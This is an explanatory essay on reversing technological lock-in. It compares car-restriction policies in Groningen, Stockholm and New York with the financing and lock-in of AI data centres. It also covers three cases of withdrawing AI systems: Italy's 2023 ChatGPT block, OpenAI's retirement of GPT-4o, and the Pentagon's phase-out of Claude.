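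In the 1920s, Americans had also mourned children killed by cars, and their cities had responded by moving pedestrians out of the road. The Dutch campaigners had the advantage of having seen what cars did to a city. Many Dutch people still cycled, too, so the campaigners were defending an alternative to the car that had declined but still worked.

Groningen, a university city in the north, went furthest. In September 1977 it introduced the first large-scale traffic circulation plan in the Netherlands, according to Tsubohara's *Politicisation, polarisation and public participation*. The city divided its centre, about 0.3 square miles, into four sectors and stopped cars from driving directly between them. Drivers could still reach any sector, but they had to take the ring road to get from one to another. Cyclists could ride straight across, so cycling became quicker than driving for many short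 trips.

The city also turned a seven-lane road into a regional bus station and created pedestrian areas around the main square. Car traffic in the inner city fell by 44 per cent, according to the paper *GRONINGEN*, and noise in the core fell by 12 decibels. Some of this traffic moved to the ring road, as the planners intended, so driving across the whole city must have fallen by less.

The council acted without first winning people over. Tsubohara and Voogd (2004) found that the deciding factor was its political power to ignore opposing views. The public was suspicious, officials could not point to a successful example elsewhere, and the council kept expert involvement and public participation to a minimum. The dispute continued into the 1980s, when businesses were still demanding looser rules (*The effect and modification of the Traffic Circulation Plan (VCP)*).

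The plan also required a new bypass for through traffic and new car parks around the centre instead of inside it, as the deputy mayor Philip Broeksma explains in Polis' *The next Groningen*. Even so, a senior planner told a reporter in the early 1990s that this was an economic programme, not an environmental one, because planning for bicycles cost less than planning for cars. By then 57 per cent of residents travelled by bicycle, according to The Independent's *Dutch see advantages in car-free centres*. *Cycling as a city changer*, a later presentation by the city's vice-mayor, de Rook, put the share at 60 per cent. Flat land and a large student population partly explain these figures.

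People in the Netherlands now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, and the Dutch have taken back many of their city streets from cars. Yet they also own more cars than ever. The country has about nine million cars for 18 million people, or one for every two, compared with fewer than one for every three when Groningen introduced its plan.

A city can have many cyclists and still have many drivers, because new cyclists often come from buses. *Drivers’ Perspectives of Car Dependence* (Metz, 2023) compares Copenhagen, where people made 28 per cent of trips by bicycle in 2018, with London, where they made 2.5 per cent. Cars had nearly the same share in both cities, 32 per cent in Copenhagen and 35 per cent in London, but public transport had 19 per cent of trips in Copenhagen and 36 per cent in London. British government guidance assumes that for every 100 new cyclists, only 24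 fewer people travel by car. A high cycling share is therefore weak evidence that people drive less, unless the city also makes driving less convenient, as Groningen did.

### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm's leading politicians did not want a congestion charge. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Green Party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, quotes the head of the charging office, who said local Social Democrats saw it as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide".

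Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win. Politicians agreed to hold one in September 2006, after the trial had ended. Eliasson considers this timing crucial.

The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Cameras at 18 points around the inner city photographed number plates, and drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed the cordon in either direction, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the cordon fell by about a fifth. Queuing times fell by 30 to 50 per cent, because removing a few cars from a nearly full road can clear much of the queue.

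When the trial ended, traffic immediately rose almost to its old level. It fell again when the government brought the charge back in August 2007. Few transport policies have been switched on, off and on again like this, so the evidence that the charge caused the fall is unusually strong. The table shows the change in traffic and the share of Stockholm residents who supported the charge.

| Date | Status of the charge | Support | Traffic across the cordon, compared with 2005 |
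|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | Planned | 43% | – |
| Late 2005 | About to start | 34% | – |
| First half of 2006 | Trial | 53% | 21% lower |
| September 2006 | Switched off | 53% (referendum) | 5–10% lower |
| December 2007 | Permanent | 65% | 19% lower |
| Late 2013 | Permanent | 72% | 22% lower |

Duranton and Turner's work on American highways suggests that when some people stop driving, others soon take their place on the road. In Stockholm, anyone drawn to the emptier roads also had to pay the congestion charge, and the traffic did not return even though the population and the number of cars kept growing.

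Most drivers hardly noticed that they had changed their habits. Their survey answers implied that private car trips across the cordon had fallen by 5 to 10 per cent, but the actual fall was about 30 per cent. On any given day, about two-thirds of the drivers who crossed the cordon did so three days a week or less. They could combine two errands or shop somewhere else without feeling that they had given up driving. Commuters who switched to public transport accounted for about two-fifths of the car trips that disappeared. Very few drivers took the untolled bypass instead.

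Opinion changed in much the same way among people who paid the charge often, people who seldom paid it and people who had no car. Among the most frequent payers, support rose from 15 per cent to 53 per cent. Self-interest cannot explain the whole change, since people without cars had no charge to pay and no driving time to save. Eliasson suggests that the benefits were larger and adapting was easier than people had expected, and that people tend to accept an arrangement once it exists. Many also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of those surveyed said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the previous year, only 13 per cent said so.

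Pedestrians in American cities had similarly got used to new traffic rules in the 1920s and come to see them as normal. In Stockholm, this tendency to accept what is familiar helped to protect a charge that limited car use. If the referendum had come before the trial, the same tendency would probably have worked against the charge, because most voters would have known only roads that were free to use.

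The referendum result was less decisive than the later polls suggest. Only residents of the city of Stockholm had a binding vote. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and the charge would have lost if all the votes had counted. But those municipalities were not typical, because only ones with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge held a vote. A later review, *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that support fell slightly after officials revised the system.

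The system cost about 1.9 billion kronor (€190 million), including its first year of operation. It then brought in a little over 800 million kronor a year, and officials put its annual running costs at about 220 million, so it could repay the 1.9 billion in just over three years. The main contractor later said that a similar system could cost half as much, because political pressure had led the city to pay for extra testing and an oversized call centre. The process took five years from the bargain with the Greens to the permanent charge, but economists and planners had been recommending the idea for decades.

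The charge had much less effect outside the inner city. Traffic on the outer approach roads fell by about 5 per cent, and carbon dioxide emissions from traffic in the county fell by 2 to 3 per cent. The new centre-right government reserved the revenue for a motorway bypass around central Stockholm. Eliasson thinks this helped the charge survive, because it signalled to motorists that there was nothing wrong with driving. American states had likewise reserved their fuel taxes for roads.

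### New York's charge and the attempt to end it

New York introduced its congestion charge without a trial or a referendum. The state legislature approved the charge in 2019, mainly to raise money for public transport. On 5 June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to begin, Governor Kathy Hochul postponed it indefinitely. Support for Stockholm's charge had also been lowest just before it began. Hochul revived the plan in November 2024 with a peak charge of $9 instead of $15, and in January 2025 drivers began paying to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street.

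The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport and collects the toll, reports that traffic in Manhattan has fallen by 15 per cent (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). The MTA has an obvious interest in the result, and a simple before-and-after comparison could pick up other changes. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, have stronger evidence on speed. They found that the toll made traffic inside the zone move 11 per cent faster, with little effect on consumer spending or the number of people on the streets. An earlier version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, explains that they compared New York with other American cities over the same months to separate the toll's effect from nationwide changes in traffic.

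Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that lead into it. Each driver there saves only a little time, but untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so most of the total benefit to drivers goes to people who pay nothing. A working paper by six economists, described in Fortune (2026), used records of about 1.6 million emergency calls and found that ambulance travel times inside the zone fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent.

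The MTA's chair, Janno Lieber, also claims that the air is cleaner, but Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality. Their finding is more reliable because it is based on a comparison with other cities.

The federal government tried to end the charge almost immediately. In February 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy moved to withdraw the previous administration's approval, and the MTA sued. On 3 March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman found Duffy's action "arbitrary and capricious" but declined to block future attempts, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*. Washington Examiner's *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government* (2026) notes that President Trump appointed Liman in his first term.

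The government appealed in June. In its brief, it argues that the case belongs in a different court and that an agency can always reconsider its own approvals. Colon (2026) ridicules the brief in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*. The second argument is more reasonable than Colon allows, since governments need some freedom to correct earlier decisions. But if a government can withdraw an approval whenever its priorities change, a city would be rash to spend years building anything that depends on it.

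Two suburban counties argued in a separate case that the toll was discriminatory and restricted their residents' right to travel, but they lost in July (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*; Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). On 18 November 2026, the Federal Highway Administration offered $100 million in grants that other large cities could use for measures including congestion charges. New York's charge was still in force, and the federal appeal was unresolved as of a week earlier.

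The charge has also become harder to remove as the MTA has come to rely on it. It raised $562 million in 2025, and the MTA expects it to finance $15 billion of improvements. The MTA has issued bonds backed by the charge, much as American states once borrowed against their fuel taxes. Anyone who abolished it would have to find another way to repay the lenders. Lieber adds that the long federal review, which had delayed the charge for years, later helped the MTA defend it in court.

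New York began charging tolls almost six years after the state law passed, and the contract to build and run the equipment was worth about $500 million. The tolls have been in place for less than two years, so it is too early to tell whether New Yorkers will own fewer cars. The charge has reduced traffic in Manhattan but has not made it easier to live without a car on Long Island.

### Car trips in five European cities

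Buehler and colleagues (2017) looked at a slower kind of change. They studied the largest cities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, where the share of trips people made by car had fallen over about 25 years. Metz gives their figures:

| City | Car share at the start | Car share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 40% | 27% |
| Munich | 40% | 33% |
| Berlin | 35% | 30% |
| Zurich | 39% | 30% |
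| Hamburg | 48% | 42% |

The average fall was eight percentage points, or about a third of a point a year. Buehler and colleagues attribute it to coordinated transport and land-use policies that made driving slower, less convenient and more expensive. This fits Groningen, Stockholm and New York, none of which relied only on improving the alternatives to driving. Stockholm added bus services for its trial, but they accounted for at most 0.1 percentage points of the 22-point fall in traffic.

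The share of trips made by car can fall while the amount of driving barely changes. Suppose the people of a city make 1 million trips a day, 40 per cent of them by car. The city then grows until they make 1.2 million, 33 per cent of them by car. The share has fallen as much as Munich's did, but the number of car trips has only gone from 400,000 to 396,000.

Metz concludes from figures like these that planners are too optimistic about how far policy can reduce car use. Even in Vienna, people made more than a quarter of their trips by car. In Britain, average car travel per person fell from 5,800 miles in 2002 to 5,000 in 2019, but the share of households with a car stayed at about 75 per cent.

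### Why reversal was possible

All three cities restricted cars in places built before most families owned one. Metz's account of travel speed helps explain why this mattered. People tend to travel for about an hour a day, so a faster vehicle lets them reach more places. The area within reach grows with the square of the speed, so a driver travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can reach four times as much area as a cyclist travelling at 15. In a crowded centre, the car may be no faster than the bicycle, and the shops are close together. In a suburb, the driver keeps the full advantage, so a city that restricts cars there cuts people off from most of the places they can reach.

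People in each city were also already using another way to travel. Before the charge, people made 60 to 65 per cent of motorised trips to and from central Stockholm by public transport, and 80 per cent in the rush hour. Groningen had bicycles and Manhattan had the subway. Eliasson warns against concluding that a city needs excellent public transport before it can charge drivers, because many people adapted by combining or dropping trips. The warning probably holds for a small charge on occasional drivers, but it would apply much less to a rule that kept people from driving to work where no bus runs.

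Emotional attachment to cars was perhaps a smaller obstacle. *Overcoming urban car dependence* (Rode, 2023) reports research which found that only 13 per cent of people in London and 16 per cent in Berlin were so attached to driving that policy would struggle to change their behaviour. But Metz cites other surveys in which pride and status matter a good deal.

Stockholm's temporary trial of a congestion charge helped because it let people vote on something they had experienced. If the charge had failed, the city could have switched off the cameras and lost about as much as it had spent on the system. This was an expensive way to keep the choice open, but it settled an argument that forecasts had not. Experts had dismissed the effect predicted by the traffic model as too large, but the prediction turned out to be about right.

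Edinburgh voted on a congestion charge before trying it, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. A trial period is not essential, since Groningen and New York made their changes without one, but their governments had to force the change through or defend it in court for much longer.

Politicians also needed pressure to act. In the Netherlands, it came from the deaths of children, followed by the oil crisis. In Stockholm, it came from a small party with the power to decide who governed, and in New York, from the need for money to repair the subway. All three places had suffered from traffic jams for years, but those alone had not been enough.

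### The cities nobody studies

These explanations are less reliable than they look because they come mostly from cities that succeeded. Buehler and colleagues chose cities where the car's share had already fallen. Suppose 100 cities adopt a similar package of policies and car use falls in 20 of them. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find the package in every one, and may recommend it elsewhere even though it failed in the other 80.

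Cities also decide for themselves whether to try to cut car use. Stockholm was an easy place to charge drivers because it has water around its centre and an excellent metro. Eliasson lists Manchester, Copenhagen and Edinburgh among the cities that tried to introduce a charge and failed. Nobody can measure what a charge would have done to traffic in those cities, so they rarely appear in studies of the effects of charging.

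Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, was a less promising place for a congestion charge than Stockholm because it is smaller, more spread out, less congested and more dependent on cars. It introduced a charge in 2013, and both traffic and opposition fell there too. But drivers in Gothenburg became less sensitive to the charge over time, while those in Stockholm became more sensitive. A charge can evidently work in a fairly car-dependent city, but its effect may not last as well.

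No low-density American suburb has yet made a comparable reversal. Politicians there have had little reason to attempt one, so this does not prove that it is impossible. Eliasson's 2014 list of failures also included New York.

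## AI data centres and their financing

American suburbs are hard to change because their houses and streets last for generations. Most of the money now going into AI data centres buys equipment that its owners expect to replace in about six years. On that basis, AI should be easier to scale back than the car. But these companies have also borrowed heavily and signed contracts that outlast some of the equipment, so stopping could still be expensive.

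### The size of the build-out

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter was outside its cloud computing business.

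In April 2026, the International Energy Agency projected in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. By November the agency had raised its estimate for 2030 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Using that much electricity in a year means drawing an average of about 114 gigawatts, compared with 55 in 2025.

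A few very large sites could account for much of the increase. According to the IEA (2025), a typical data centre of a big cloud company uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one then under construction would use as much as 2 million. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. If companies built all of them and ran them at full power all year, the sites would use 438 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects that some planned data centres will never be built, and it sees shortages of grid connections, memory chips and gas turbines holding back the rest.

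### How long the equipment lasts

The table lists what the money pays for. The lifespans given for servers and buildings are those Fitzgerald quotes from the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Asset | Life | Other uses | Who loses if AI demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About 6 years | Other heavy computing | The owner, then its lenders |
| Buildings | 7 to 40 years | Other data storage and computing | The owner, or a tenant or guarantor who has promised to keep paying |
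| Grid connections | Decades | Factories or other large users nearby | The utility's other customers, unless the data centre must pay for capacity it does not use |
| Power plants | Decades | Supplying the grid, if they have a connection | The plant's owner, or a buyer with a long contract |
| Long-term power contracts | Often ten years or more | Reselling the electricity | The buyer, if the market price has fallen |

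In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent on data centres. Suppose a company spends $100 in those proportions and then stops. Six years later, the equipment is worth nothing in its accounts, and the buildings are worth about $5 if they last seven years or $30 if they last 40. A six-year-old highway would still carry as much traffic as when it opened.

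These are accountants' estimates, and a server may keep working after six years. Its owner may still want to replace it, because newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. The buildings can also go out of date. The IEA calculates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. By then, a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A hall designed for the servers of 2020 would probably need new wiring and cooling to hold such racks.

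Having a building already makes the next round of spending easier to justify. If costs are split as Alphabet's are, a company with a suitable building has to earn a return on only the $65 it spends on new servers, rather than the $100 it would spend starting from nothing. Roads and suburbs lasted partly because they could also be renewed piece by piece. The effect is weaker for data centres, because the servers wear out quickly and make up most of the cost.

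### What happens if demand falls

AI companies could have too many servers even if people keep using AI more. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If companies can answer ten times as many questions with the same machines, but people ask only five times as many, half the machines would be idle.

So far, AI use has grown faster than its energy efficiency. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people turned to more demanding uses. Generating a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists rebound effects and path dependence among the ways that AI's environmental harm can grow. Rebound, in which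 greater efficiency leads to more use, resembles the induced demand that fills new highways, but nobody has measured it for AI nearly as carefully as Duranton and Turner measured induced demand for roads. AI use might have grown almost as fast without the efficiency gains.

If demand fell, most of the servers would keep running. Their purchase price is a sunk cost, so an owner has no reason to switch them off as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost.

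If the owner goes bankrupt, someone else can buy the server cheaply and run it at a profit. The main effect on customers would be cheaper AI, and they might well use more of it. The supply of computing would shrink only when the servers wore out, because nobody would replace them until a new one could again earn back its price. A financial crash is therefore a poor way to reduce a society's dependence on AI. It could ruin many investors and still leave several years of cheap computing, during which more businesses would reorganise their work around AI.

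### Power plants and grid connections

Grid connections and power plants are the parts of the build-out that last about as long as highways. Electricity companies have to decide how much to build before they know how much power a data centre will use. According to the IEA, operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they initially need.

Suppose a utility spends the equivalent of $50 million a year on lines and substations for a data centre that has asked for 500 megawatts. It plans to recover the money by charging $100,000 a year for each megawatt the data centre uses. If the data centre uses only 300 megawatts, it pays $30 million, and the utility has to recover the other $20 million from households and other businesses. If the utility charges for the 500 megawatts reserved, the operator pays the full $50 million even though it overestimated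 its demand. The IEA points out that policymakers ultimately decide how to divide such costs.

Where a region has spare power plants, a data centre can lower its neighbours' electricity bills rather than raise them, because a large, steady customer pays part of the fixed costs. If the data centre closes, the remaining customers have to cover those costs alone, and their bills rise. Residents who never wanted the data centre could therefore have a good reason to keep it open.

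Some American developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas rather than wait for a grid connection. A plant isolated from the grid needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden peaks in demand, and the IEA finds that developers therefore have to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre needs. About a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building, and by 2030 such plants may supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts, mostly in the United States.

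A gas plant with no grid connection has only one customer. If that customer leaves, the owner can sell the turbines, which are currently scarce because orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. But if the customer left because of a slump in AI, the same slump would reduce the shortage and make the turbines harder to sell.

Companies also support new power plants by signing power purchase agreements, contracts to buy electricity at an agreed price for years ahead. Developers can use these contracts to get bank loans for construction. Technology companies signed 40 per cent of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026), a summary of the agency's figures. Suppose a company has agreed to buy a million megawatt-hours a year from a wind farm at $60 each, and then no longer needs them. If it can resell the power for $45 a megawatt-hour, it loses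 $15 million a year until the contract ends, while the wind farm still receives the agreed price as long as the company can pay.

Agreements for nuclear power are less firm. Data centre operators' conditional deals with developers of small modular reactors grew from 25 gigawatts to 45 in about a year. Either side may be able to withdraw if the conditions are not met, so these deals reflect the companies' hopes more than their financial obligations.

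A country that gave up most of its AI would still have a use for many of the new power plants, especially those on the grid, so their long life alone does not tie them to AI. A wind farm or a transmission line can serve hospitals and heat pumps as well as servers, whereas a motorway junction is of little use to anyone except drivers. The gas plants would have a longer-lasting effect on the climate if they kept running. Kitson reports that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres will rise by 70 per cent by 2030, although the IEA expects them to be only about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity even in 2035.

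### Bonds, leases and guarantees

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their own profits. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies that Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of bonds and other notes and $12.4 billion of shares.

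The Bank of England estimates that bonds issued by the largest cloud companies for AI will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion. That would be about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimates that these companies have a total of more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises to pay that do not appear among the debts in a company's accounts.

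Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how such a commitment can arise. Meta is providing 20 per cent of their expected $41 billion cost, and other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will start paying rent on the data centres in 2028 and 2029. If AI demand falls before then, the lease determines who bears the loss. The investors bear it if the tenant can leave early, and the tenant bears it if it has promised to pay for many years.

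A company that guarantees another company's payments can still bear losses it seemed to have avoided. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees in Alphabet's quarterly filing, covering other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant in one of those buildings stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. This makes lenders safer, but in an AI slump Alphabet would face these claims while its own AI business was also suffering.

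Some of the companies also invest in their own customers. Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture that has a $16.8 billion contract with Google. If Crux AI failed, Google could lose both its investment and the sales. The contract is only about 3 per cent of Alphabet's $567.7 billion in contracted future revenue, so Alphabet could easily bear this loss. The Bank of England is more concerned about many such links together. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others.

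Alphabet has also committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, including chips, servers and electricity, and to future leases worth another $130.5 billion. Some of these commitments run past 2031. Alphabet therefore cannot scale back just by letting its present servers wear out, because it has already agreed to buy more. However, the purchases also include video rights, so not all of the money is for data centres, and Alphabet has a very profitable advertising business to pay it from. Suppliers may also prefer renegotiating a contract to suing their largest customer.

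Borrowing makes the build-out more painful to stop but also easier to interrupt. The IEA notes that data centres now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building depends on what investors expect to earn. If lenders lost confidence, they could halt new projects within months, faster than most legislatures could. However, lenders respond to expected profits, so they could keep funding a harmful technology if they expected it to be profitable.

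### Growth, jobs and tax revenue

A government may come to depend on data-centre construction even if its own offices hardly use AI. The Bank of England says AI investment has helped support global growth. The IEA reports that five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. That would add $300 billion to the world's spending. Investing another $700 billion in 2027 would add nothing further to growth, and going back to $400 billion would take $300 billion away from the world's spending. Officials who want AI to keep supporting growth therefore need investment to keep rising, which commits them to much more than keeping the existing data centres open.

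Building a data centre takes many workers, but running one takes few relative to its cost, so a region that relies on the construction jobs will soon need another project. Regions depended more on carmakers, because a car factory employs thousands of people for as long as it makes cars.

Local tax revenue can also create dependence. Servers lose value, so a town that taxes them as property collects less each year unless the owner keeps replacing them. The town may therefore find it hard to refuse the owner's next request for land or water.

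A state can instead compete for data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. If the tax rate were 6 per cent and equipment made up the same share of investment as at Alphabet, the state would lose $3.90 for every $100 invested, assuming the company would have come anyway. It would lose a similar amount again when the company replaced its servers about six years later. Each replacement would also give the state a chance to end the exemption, but the company could respond by putting its next servers in another state. States do not face this risk with highways, which cannot be moved.

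Share prices matter because pension funds and households own so much of the technology industry. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited. This suggests that the financial system can absorb a large fall in AI shares, but it is little evidence of how the system would cope with a longer slump in which borrowers could not repay their debts.

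### Whether governments would rescue AI companies

The argument for rescuing AI companies, as the US government rescued GM and Chrysler, is that their failure could spread through the financial system. Banks and bond funds might suffer heavy losses together, and the Bank of England warns that investors with large losses on shares could be forced to sell government bonds as well. If officials stepped in to protect the financial system, the AI companies would also benefit.

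One argument against a rescue is that the servers would keep running under new owners, so a government could let shareholders and lenders take their losses without depriving anyone of AI. Alphabet's profits suggest that the richest companies could also survive a large loss. The firms most likely to need help are therefore smaller data centre operators and AI developers whose customers could go elsewhere. Governments would also find a rescue harder to afford. The Bank of England reports that public debts are still rising relative to national incomes, and that interest rates on government bonds in several rich countries are close to their highest in two decades. It adds that demand for capital to build data centres may be pushing interest rates up.

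A government could protect the banks directly and let the AI companies go bankrupt, which would probably be cheaper and would not commit it to any one technology. But officials can depend on an industry long before it needs a rescue. A finance minister who is counting on $300 billion of extra investment has a reason to delay a safety rule that might discourage it, even if no company has asked for a delay. The financing may therefore have its largest effect by discouraging governments from passing laws.

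### Local opposition

Residents have begun to resist data centres, and the IEA describes public acceptance as a growing problem for the industry. People worry about electricity prices and the environment, and surveys also show concern about AI's effect on jobs. Planning departments are struggling with the number of applications.

As in the freeway revolts, opponents of a data centre probably have their best chance of stopping it before construction starts. Once it is open, the town has tax revenue to lose and the utility has power lines to pay for. Schön and colleagues recommend that governments require an assessment of a project's environmental and wider risks before any major expansion of AI infrastructure, and this timing makes sense for the same reason. Their report is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it cannot show how many harmful projects such assessments would stop.

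A town's refusal of a data centre has less effect on AI than a cancelled freeway had on driving in San Francisco, because people can use data centres hundreds of miles away. The town avoids the noise and new power lines, but its residents can use AI as much as before, and the company can apply to another town. If many places refused at once, however, the delay could be considerable, because sites with enough electricity are already scarce.

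## Three attempts to withdraw an AI system already in use

Withdrawing an AI system that people already use can change how they use AI much more than refusing a data centre in their town, which has little effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI removed its own model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025 and again in 2026, and the US Department of Defense gave up Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. In all three cases, most users could turn to another AI system. The cases are therefore good evidence about dependence on a particular supplier, but much weaker evidence about what it would take to do without AI.

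### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority banned the chatbot over privacy concerns, and users in Italy lost access until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, points out that the authority gave no warning. Because nobody could prepare for the ban, researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after it.

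*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate of the block's effect. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days, measured by releases, which are versions of software that other people can download. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. On a typical day about 2.4 per cent of them released something, and the block cut this to roughly 1.2 per cent. Other measures of their activity showed no clear change, and releases were back to normal by the third working day.

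A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it began, and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) were about 10 per cent more likely to get something done in the first two days of the block. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The paper cites a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong.

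*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent, and it fell most among the least experienced. Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so this longer study is probably the better guide.

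Even the 6.4 per cent figure may be a poor guide to life without AI, because programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Many people also bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location.

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. According to a summary by the investment company Mirova, Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7 per cent worse on the stock market during the ban than comparable European firms. Losing one chatbot for a month could hardly have cost the firms that much, so investors may have feared further restrictions.

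In early 2023 few employers had organised their work around ChatGPT, so the block is mostly of historical interest. It came at the stage when, according to Collingridge, a technology is still easy to control. The authority also wanted only to make OpenAI deal with its privacy concerns, and it let ChatGPT return once the company had responded.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without notice. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and many of them had used GPT-4o for more than a year. Some had adapted their writing or other work to the way it answered. Others treated it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. After a day of protest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

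The second attempt succeeded. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite another protest. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users.

Users had two weeks' notice this time, and six months had passed since GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI also said that the earlier complaints had influenced its newer models, which let users choose a warmer style. But the 0.1 per cent figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because users who did not pay could no longer select it. Streetcar lines similarly lost riders as service got worse, until they had too few to stay open.

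For people who used GPT-4o for work, the main difficulty in leaving was probably learning how to get similar results from a newer model. Leaving was harder for people who were attached to GPT-4o, because they wanted that particular model and a better one was no substitute. This is an unusual form of supplier dependence. Drivers may also become attached to an old car, but the manufacturer cannot take it away from them.

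### How Claude became part of military work

The Department of Defense had much more to undo. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March 2026. Military staff used Claude to search large collections of data, and many wrote software with its programming tool, Claude Code.

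Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform built with the technology company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, the retired general Jack Shanahan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Palantir had used Claude Code to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), so replacing Claude meant rebuilding parts of the software as well as connecting a different model.

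Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

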